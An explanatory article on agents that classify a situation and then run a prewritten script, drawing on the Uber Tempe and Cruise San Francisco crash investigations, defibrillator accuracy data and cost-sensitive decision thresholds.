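# Agents that choose a scripted action from an uncertain classification

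## What is an agent that classifies first and then runs a script?

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi's software classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over, a standard response after a collision, and dragged the pedestrian underneath it.

An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. An agent with a classify-then-act design, like the taxi, gives its situation a single label and then runs a sequence of actions that its designers wrote in advance for that label. The sequence is called a script or playbook, and the responses the agent can choose from are called branches. The true state is what is actually happening, which can differ from the label. Here the label was "side impact" and the true state was a person under the car. Cruise's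 *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the taxi's operator filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a "collision detection subsystem" that registered the impact and chose a response based on a few of its features, such as who else was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the response was to pull over, and in others it was to stay put.

Artificial intelligence textbooks call the simplest form of this design a "simple reflex agent". The agent interprets its input as a state, finds the rule whose condition matches that state, and carries out the rule's action.

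### From sensor data to action

A system that reads traffic signs from a moving car shows the first steps in detail. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built one on a small onboard computer. A camera supplies video frames, and a detector marks the regions of a frame that may hold a sign, without settling which sign. A neural network then gives each region a set of scores, one for each of 41 categories of sign. The scores are never negative and they add up to one, so they look like probabilities. The system takes the category with the highest score as its label:

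$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image region, $c$ runs over the categories and $\hat{y}$ is the label. A classify-then-act agent then looks up $\hat{y}$ in a table of scripts and executes the matching script.

The lookup receives only the label. With two labels, scores of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 select the same script, which runs with the same speed and force either way. Later steps can't respond to uncertainty by braking a little earlier or waiting for another video frame, because they never receive the scores. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for a popular machine-learning library, advises programmers to treat classification as two problems, estimating the probabilities and then deciding what to do about them. By default, however, the library combines the two. In the manual's worked example, a classifier gives one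 case a 0.96 probability of belonging to the positive class, but the function that programmers call for an answer returns only "1", as it would for a probability of 0.51.

Some of the uncertainty that an agent discards when it classifies would not have changed its action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), a paper on self-driving, proposes judging an uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the vehicle's plan, and not by its size alone. If "van" and "lorry" lead to the same script, an even split between them is harmless. Uncertainty between classes that call for different scripts can lead to the wrong action. Suppose a car scores a collision as 40% side impact, 30% frontal impact and 30% person under the car, and that it should pull over only after a side impact and otherwise stay where it is. If it acts on the highest score, it pulls over, even though there is a 60% probability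 that it should stay put. It would stay put if it added up the probabilities for each action before choosing.

Self-driving software loses information about uncertainty in this way between its components. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) note that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive, even when some of their modules give highly uncertain outputs. They compared two programs, HAICU and Trajectron++, that forecast where nearby road users will go. The programs share a core, but only HAICU also takes in the probability of each label for each road user. The same planner was tested with each program's forecasts in simulated traffic. Planning eight seconds ahead, it scored 0.79 overall with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++; at three seconds the scores were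 0.72 and 0.64. This evidence is indirect because the simulated scenarios contained no label probabilities, so HAICU's advantage there can only have come from what it learned in training. A crude forecast in which every road user keeps its present velocity also scored 0.72 at eight seconds, so part of the gap reflects how badly Trajectron++ did.

### Small changes and large jumps

Selecting the highest score also makes the agent's behaviour change abruptly, because where two scores cross, an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch the agent from one script to another. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) measured how often image classifiers change their label when a photograph is shifted by a single pixel, much as a slight turn of the camera would shift it. For DINOv2, a large vision model and the most accurate one tested, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 2.4%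 of the time, and for about 6.5% of the photographs at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed it. For ResNet-50, the older network that Mishra and colleagues use to read signs, that share was between 13% and 14%. Better networks can lower these rates, but the abrupt switch remains because it comes from the selection step.

An agent that classifies first and then runs a script resembles an on-off thermostat, except that its two outputs may be as different as "drive" and "stand still". Let $e$ be the temperature a room should have minus the temperature a sensor measures. The thermostat runs the heater at full power when $e > 0$ and shuts it off when $e < 0$, so near zero a change of a hundredth of a degree can switch the heater between off and full power. A proportional controller sets the power to $u = ke$, with $k$ a constant, up to the heater's limit, so a small error in the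 measurement produces a small error in the heating.

Proportional responses don't suit every choice, because the action halfway between two good ones is often terrible. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, gives the example of a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who can safely steer left or right but would hit the tree by averaging the two. He also shows that no mechanism can guarantee a choice between discrete options, on a continuous input, within a fixed time. The state of a physical mechanism after $t$ seconds is a continuous function of its starting state. If some starting states lead to "left" by time $t$ and others to "right", then some in between must lead to neither, however large $t$ is. A rule such as "stop if you cannot decide" doesn't solve the problem, because the mechanism must then decide whether it can decide. Lamport thinks that perception itself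 probably has this form, since it sorts a continuous pattern of light into "chair" or "table". In computer circuits the problem is real but manageable, because with good design the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed.

In video, the jump appears as flicker, where blur, headlights or a passing obstruction can make a sign's label alternate from frame to frame. Mishra and colleagues reduce this by taking the most frequent of the last five labels for each sign. If that label is frequent enough and its average score is high enough, the system locks it until strong contrary evidence appears. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over labelling each frame separately, but it slows the system's response when the sign really is a different one.

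### Two kinds of error

An agent that watches for one condition can err in two directions. A false positive is acting on a condition that is absent, and a false negative is failing to act on one that is present. The automated external defibrillator, the machine that bystanders attach to a person who has collapsed, makes a convenient example because it has only two labels. It analyses the heart's electrical activity and advises a shock if the rhythm is one that a shock can correct. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children outside hospital, checked the machine's advice against expert readings of 1,600 recordings:

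| True state | Shock advised | No shock advised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockable rhythm | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Non-shockable rhythm | 3 | 1,512 | 1,515 |
| Total | 79 | 1,521 | 1,600 |

The machine produced nine false negatives and three false positives. The first row shows that it caught 76 of 85 shockable rhythms, or 89%. The first column shows that it advised a shock for 79 recordings, of which 76, or 96%, were truly shockable. Someone who has just heard the machine advise a shock needs this second percentage. It is the posterior probability, the probability of a true state given what the system has observed.

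The posterior probability depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition was among the recordings. Here it was 85 in 1,600, about 5%. Suppose the same machine, with the same error rates, were used where only one recording in a thousand is shockable. Out of 100,000 recordings, 100 would be shockable, and the machine would detect about 89 of them. It would also advise a shock for about 198 of the other 99,900. The posterior probability would drop from 96% to 31%, so a label that is reliable in an ambulance may be much less reliable in a shopping centre full of healthy people.

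Totals can also obscure which cases the machine gets wrong. It detected 71 of 73 recordings of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic quivering that most often calls for a shock, but only three of six with a fainter form of it and two of six with a very fast regular rhythm. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that most of the risk comes from the rarer true states.

### Why designers use scripts

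The design still has advantages. Because the set of scripts is fixed, engineers can test each one before anyone's life depends on it, and a regulator can certify them. After an accident, an investigator who has the log can see which label the system assigned and which script it ran. Looking up a script also takes almost no time, which matters when a patient's heart has stopped and the alternative is to work out a plan.

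*Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms* reports that the American Heart Association recommends that defibrillators detect more than 90% of shockable rhythms and correctly identify more than 95% of other rhythms as non-shockable, rising to more than 99% for normal heartbeats. A laboratory can check these rates by counting results, as in the table above. However, the test recordings must be free of interference and contain a single rhythm, which is not always the case during a real rescue.

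People in emergencies work the same way. A pilot who sees a fire warning identifies the engine and runs the engine-fire checklist. A resuscitation team identifies the heart rhythm and follows the steps for it. This helps because few people improvise well under pressure, and a team can act without discussion when everyone knows the script.

However, the case for scripts depends on the classification being accurate enough. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers by the AI company Anthropic, describes this design as "routing", in which a language model classifies an input and sends it to a specialised follow-up task. The guide credits fixed workflows with predictability and consistency, and recommends routing where the categories are distinct and the classification can be accurate. Testing a script thoroughly establishes what will happen once a label is assigned, but not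 how often the label will be right. Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the expected loss of each branch, which is its loss averaged over the possible true states.

This design is used where a response has to be fast or uniform. Cars use it to brake in an emergency and to respond after a crash. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend. Many other aircraft functions switch between modes, which can cause mode confusion, where the crew misjudge which mode is active. In computer security, a playbook may cut a machine off from the network as soon as an alert is labelled "malware". Customer-service software uses a milder version. Anthropic's *Ticket routing* explains how a language model can sort support requests into predefined categories by type, urgency and the expertise they need. Some chatbots switch to a prepared response when a classifier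 flags a message as dangerous.

Implanted defibrillators may be the purest case, because they act without asking anyone. For patients who had already survived a dangerous rhythm, *Clinical performance of subcutaneous vs. transvenous implantable defibrillator* describes settings that divide the continuous range of heart rates into zones, each with its own script. Thirty heartbeat intervals at 250 beats per minute counted as ventricular fibrillation and led to shocks. A lower zone, beginning at about 187 beats per minute, led to up to three rounds of rapid pacing and up to eight shocks.

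### Three kinds of fault

When such an agent does harm, the fault may be a wrong label, a bad script or a missing script, and the repairs differ.

When the classification is wrong, the agent runs a sound script in the wrong situation. A consensus statement by European heart-rhythm specialists, *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias*, reproduces a recording in which an implanted device classified electrical noise from a damaged electrode as ventricular fibrillation. The device delivered a shock, which set off real fibrillation. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a registry study of patients with a newer type of implant, estimated that 7.1% had at least one unneeded shock within a year. The most common cause was the device picking up signals from outside the heart.

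A bad script does harm even when the label is right. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises the San Francisco taxi for moving off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before any remote operator could look at the scene. Even with a perfect collision classifier, the taxi would have made the same hasty manoeuvre after every genuine side impact.

A script is missing when the designers never provided for the true state. The taxi's software had forecast paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other, so it did not prepare for a person landing in its lane. This fault is the hardest to detect from inside the system because the scores add up to one over the labels that exist. A situation outside the list still gets a label, sometimes with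 a high score, and some script still runs. Unless the designers have added a reject option, which lets the classifier give no label, the log will look like that of an ordinary case. The technical investigators of the San Francisco crash reported no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond broken parts to what a system was never able to do.

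## What happened when self-driving cars acted on a wrong label?

Investigators have used the cars' own data to reconstruct two crashes almost moment by moment. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car kept changing its label for her and did almost nothing until it was too late. In the San Francisco crash of October 2023, one wrong label led the car to start a manoeuvre that badly injured someone it had already hit.

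### Tempe: a label that kept changing

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. At about 10 pm it was travelling at 44 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The woman was walking across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. It kept detecting her until it hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian.

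Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the label to help predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary, so the object counted as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but it discarded them whenever the label changed.

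The NTSB's table of the car's data shows the result. The first detection came from radar, and the later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
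| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Until the last second and a half, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. Her positions over two or three seconds would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to use some of her past positions, it had only a fraction of a second of data, which it combined with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes.

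The correct label, pedestrian, would have helped only if the software had kept it. Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road as a goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could forecast such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously labelled the person a pedestrian. This gap was foreseeable, because Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for such encounters.

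At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds it had again classified her as a bicycle, she was directly in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software registered an emergency only at that point.

### One second of suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The supervising operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun.

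When the second ended, the software chose between two scripts. If it could still prevent the collision by braking within its limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it responded more weakly despite the greater danger, sounding an alert and beginning to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

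Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, which would make the car take extreme action against hazards that did not exist. In an earlier version of this explanation, reported by Just Auto, Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no visible reason can be hit from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's self-driving cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms.

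The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when the car could no longer avoid a collision. This combination made the operator the main safeguard in the cases where she had the least time to react.

Removing the delay alone would not have saved much speed, because the car was also limited in how quickly it could increase braking. It needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph if it had braked at once within its limits. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the increase in braking from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. To avoid her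 altogether, the car would have had to respond during the four seconds before those final 1.2 seconds, while her label was switching.

### The operator and Uber's decisions

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash.

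The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB treated the changing label as an expected limitation of unfinished software and did not include it in the probable cause, but held that Uber should have protected people against it.

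Uber's test cars had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB said that the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice a hazard or remind her of her duties. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018.

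The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber's setup switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the scene on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard version of the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

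When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's system stayed on because Uber had solved the radar conflict. Each car again carried two people. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

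Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. A slower car has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake, so the result does not show how often the new software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

The unstable label therefore made the car respond late, mostly because the software discarded information each time the label changed. It does not explain why safeguards were missing. Even with the same changing labels, an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's braking system might have too.

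### San Francisco: a frontal impact labelled as a side impact

In San Francisco, the dangerous label described where on the car the impact had happened. The main technical evidence is in a filing in which the taxi's operator, Cruise (2024), released a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired to find the technical cause. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two documents' timelines and reached a more critical view of the taxi's design.

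The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal and crossed the taxi's lane. During the 2.6 seconds she spent there, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the taxi's path.

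| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
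| 3.8 | Its traction control responds to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations makes it begin to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final rest |

In its second movement the taxi dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph.

After a collision, Cruise's software needed one label for what the taxi had hit and another for where on the taxi the impact was. The first label had only two categories, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for vulnerable people, which included everything else. In the final seconds before the collision, the taxi recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent found that this did not affect what the taxi did after the collision, because the software treated an unidentified object the same way as a pedestrian.

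The second label was wrong because the software located the impact from where it had tracked the object just beforehand. The lidar sensors could by then detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it rated this collision as less severe and ran a script called an "outermost lane stop", which moves the taxi to the edge of the road.

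### Why pulling over seemed safe

Cruise had designed this script as a fallback for when the taxi couldn't continue normally. It was meant to bring the taxi to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Arizona's rules for driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, define this as a low-risk mode in which a vehicle "achieves a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, after its driving system fails. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition doesn't have to carry the lowest possible risk. The industry's standard requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

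A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit by another vehicle or block an ambulance. City emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to this criticism, though the public parts of the investigation give no reason beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise wrote in its recall report that it had designed the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks and "other disruption" after a collision.

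Leaving the lane reduces the danger from other traffic, but with a person under the taxi, the main danger was the taxi moving at all. The script had no step to check for someone underneath before it started. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a crash until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath. If it can't, he thinks it should wait briefly for remote help, even if it blocks traffic.

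The taxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the side-impact script's requirement for a stopping place, so the script need not have moved it. But the taxi's digital map had a wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. Exponent listed the map error as a contributing factor. The taxi started moving only because the wrong impact label selected the script and the wrong map label made the script look for another place to stop. Koopman replies that mapping errors are inevitable and that a post-crash response must remain safe despite them.

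### What limited the harm

The taxi braked hard before the collision without a correct label for the woman. Its software had lost reliable track of her but still detected "occupied space" ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to assume that such a space might contain a pedestrian. Uber's software in Tempe handled unidentified objects less cautiously, treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were in the car's path.

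Koopman calculates that the taxi waited about half a second after the woman entered its lane before braking aggressively, and that it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Most of the slowing came after the impact.

The second safeguard monitored the taxi's own movement. The woman's body resisted the taxi and made a wheel spin. As the difference between the wheels' rotations built up, the software classed the taxi as partly disabled and ended the pullover. Nothing in this process identified a person. Without this safeguard, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that it was gradual, and Cruise's safety report also describes it that way. The taxi took another three seconds to come to rest.

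A camera on the taxi's left side captured her feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under a car. The lidar sensors' blind spot explains why the taxi mislocated the impact, but the taxi also had camera evidence that someone was underneath it.

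### Disagreements about the cause

Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's law firm, emphasised that the crash would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver of the Nissan. Koopman calls this narrowly true but insufficient, because other road users will inevitably cause emergencies that a robotaxi must respond to. Some Cruise staff had described the sequence as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

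The software assigned the wrong impact label only when the taxi first hit the woman, so the label cannot have caused that collision. The earlier problem was that the software did not consider that the Nissan might hit her. Koopman also criticises the taxi for accelerating while she was in the crosswalk, because California law requires drivers to slow down then. A slower taxi would have had more time to react when she came back into its lane.

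Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi could have avoided her completely by commanding its brakes 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the taxi would have had about two seconds to respond to that collision before it needed to brake. If it had waited until she landed in its lane, it would have had to react instantly.

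Exponent's comparison with a human driver has more support. Exponent estimated that people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and the woman was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit her, but others might not have seen that collision because of glare or the windscreen frame. Koopman objects that the analysis compares the taxi with either a human or an immature robot, depending on which makes the taxi's behaviour look acceptable.

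The dragging is a clearer case of harm from a wrong label. Exponent named the false side-impact finding as the root cause of the second movement. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman puts more weight on Cruise's decision to let the taxi move by itself after hitting something that the company had to assume was a person. Both accounts fit the evidence, since either the correct label or a rule to wait for human approval would have kept the taxi still.

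Cruise had remote staff in Arizona, several hundred miles away, but they did not continuously supervise the driving and intervened only when a taxi requested help. The taxi requested help after the collision but began to pull over without waiting for an answer. The staff connected within five seconds, but the dragging had already begun. Koopman argues that a safety driver inside the taxi could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the taxi before the first impact. He thinks Cruise removed safety drivers too early.

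A wrong label also slowed the company's response. Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it to a major crash with injury and call in more staff. It soon abandoned its written plan for major incidents, reportedly because the plan required too much manual work. Managers then concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the whole crash.

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators. It relied on a video to show the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted some of the screenings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The suspension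 therefore resulted from how people handled the crash as well as from what the taxi did.

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should stay still. It said that with the updated software, the taxi would have remained stationary after the San Francisco collision. The update addresses the dragging, but not the taxi's failure to anticipate the first collision.

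Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and about 5% at one per 100 million. A single crash can't establish the rate, but this one makes the higher rate more plausible.

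The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. According to the agency's summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), the reports it reviewed included five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the vehicle had tried to avoid the collision.

Cruise had also corrected the opposite error. The recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) covers 1,194 Cruise vehicles whose software could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

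## How do the costs of error decide which branch to run?

Cruise's two recalls dealt with opposite errors. Making one kind of error rarer usually makes the other more common, so designers have to judge how much worse one is than the other. They can record that judgement in a cost matrix, a table that rates how bad it is to run each branch in each true state.

### Branches against true states

The following cost matrix is for a car that has just detected a collision. The numbers are invented for illustration, and one unit is the cost of blocking a lane needlessly.

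| Branch | Side impact, nobody underneath | Person underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 0 | 200 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 |

Research on classifiers often lists the costs of error in a table of predicted classes against actual classes. The classic source, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), uses such a table and treats a prediction as a decision to act as if the predicted class were the true one. This works when every label has its own script. When several labels share a script, it can lead designers to penalise confusing one of those labels with another, even though the agent would run the same script either way.

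If, for example, the labels "frontal impact" and "rear impact" both lead to staying put, confusing them adds no cost. Let $C(b,s)$ be the cost of branch $b$ in true state $s$, and let $\sigma(\ell)$ be the script for label $\ell$. The cost of assigning label $\ell$ is then $C(\sigma(\ell),s)$, which is the same for any two labels with the same script. Partly for this reason, Autor, Caplin and colleagues define costs and benefits over actions and true classes in *Misaligned by Design* (2025), and they mention that a misdiagnosis may cost less if it leads to similar treatment.

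Which classifier is better depends on the consequences of its errors as well as how often it makes them. One classifier might mislabel 10% of collisions, but only by confusing frontal with rear impacts. Another might mislabel just 1%, but always by labeling a person under the car as a side impact. The second is more accurate, but its errors cause an average loss of 2 units per collision, while the first one's errors cause none.

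Weighting errors by their cost can also greatly change how well a real classifier scores. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested a model that detects toxic online comments. They gave each comment an error cost that rose with the agreement among its human raters. The model got 5.3% of the comments wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the cost of getting them all wrong, because most of its errors were on comments that had divided the raters, which had low costs by definition. For a car that has hit someone, the hardest case to recognise may instead be the one where an error does the most harm.

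### The rule of least expected cost

The expected cost of a branch is an average of its costs, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the true states:

$$E(b \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, C(b,s)$$

Here $x$ is what the agent has observed. The rule is to run the branch with the lowest expected cost.

In the example, if $p$ is the probability that a person is underneath, pulling over has an expected cost of $200p$ and staying put has an expected cost of $1-p$. Pulling over is better only if $200p < 1-p$, so $p$ must be below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. When $p$ is 5%, the expected cost is 10 for pulling over and 0.95 for staying put, so the car should stay put even though "side impact" is 95% likely to be the right label. For Elkan, the essence of the subject is that it can be best to act as if one class is true when another is more probable.

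At 5%, staying put does less expected harm whenever dragging someone is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a lane, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 200. An agent that always runs the script for its most likely label in effect treats every wrong choice as equally bad, so with two branches its threshold is 50%.

The general threshold for two branches comes from the same comparison. Suppose one branch is right when a condition is present and the other is right when it is absent. Let $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and let $C_{TP}$ and $C_{TN}$ be the costs of correctly acting and correctly not acting. Acting is cheaper when

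$$p\,C_{TP} + (1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,C_{TN}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the agent should act:

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

For the car, the condition is a person underneath and "acting" means staying put, so $C_{FP}$ is 1 and $C_{FN}$ is 200. When correct choices have zero cost, the threshold simplifies to $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a paper on detecting faults in optical networks, applies this version to its classifiers.

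The derivation requires each error to cost more than the correct choice in the same true state. If this fails for only one state, one branch costs no more than the other in either state, so the agent can run it without using the probabilities. Elkan extends this to larger tables, where an agent never needs a branch if some other branch costs the same or less in every true state.

Only differences between entries for the same true state affect the choice. The pedestrian in San Francisco had serious injuries before the taxi started to pull over. Those injuries would add the same amount to both entries in the "person underneath" column, so they would cancel out. Multiplying the whole table by a positive constant doesn't affect the choice either, since it only changes the unit.

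The costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing an honest one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2%, so a fixed threshold would be wrong for most payments.

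### Inconsistent baselines

Elkan warns that people who fill in a cost matrix can easily measure its entries from different starting points. His example is a table published with a well-known set of German credit data:

| Branch | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

Denying a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the first row should be equal. The 1 is profit the bank missed, compared with having made the loan, while the 5 is money it lost, compared with its position before the decision.

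To show the contradiction, Elkan compares two groups of four customers. One group contains a customer for each cell of the table, so the bank earns 1, loses 5 and ends up 4 worse off. In the other group, all four customers receive and repay loans, so the bank earns 4. The bank's results for the two groups differ by 8, but the total costs in the table are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The faulty table still leads to the right decision on each loan. A consistent version has 0 in both cells for denial, 5 for approving a defaulter and −1 for approving someone who repays. The two versions differ only by a constant within the "would repay" column, so under both, denial is the better choice when the probability of default is above 1 in 6. But the inconsistency distorts comparisons between groups with different numbers of customers who would repay.

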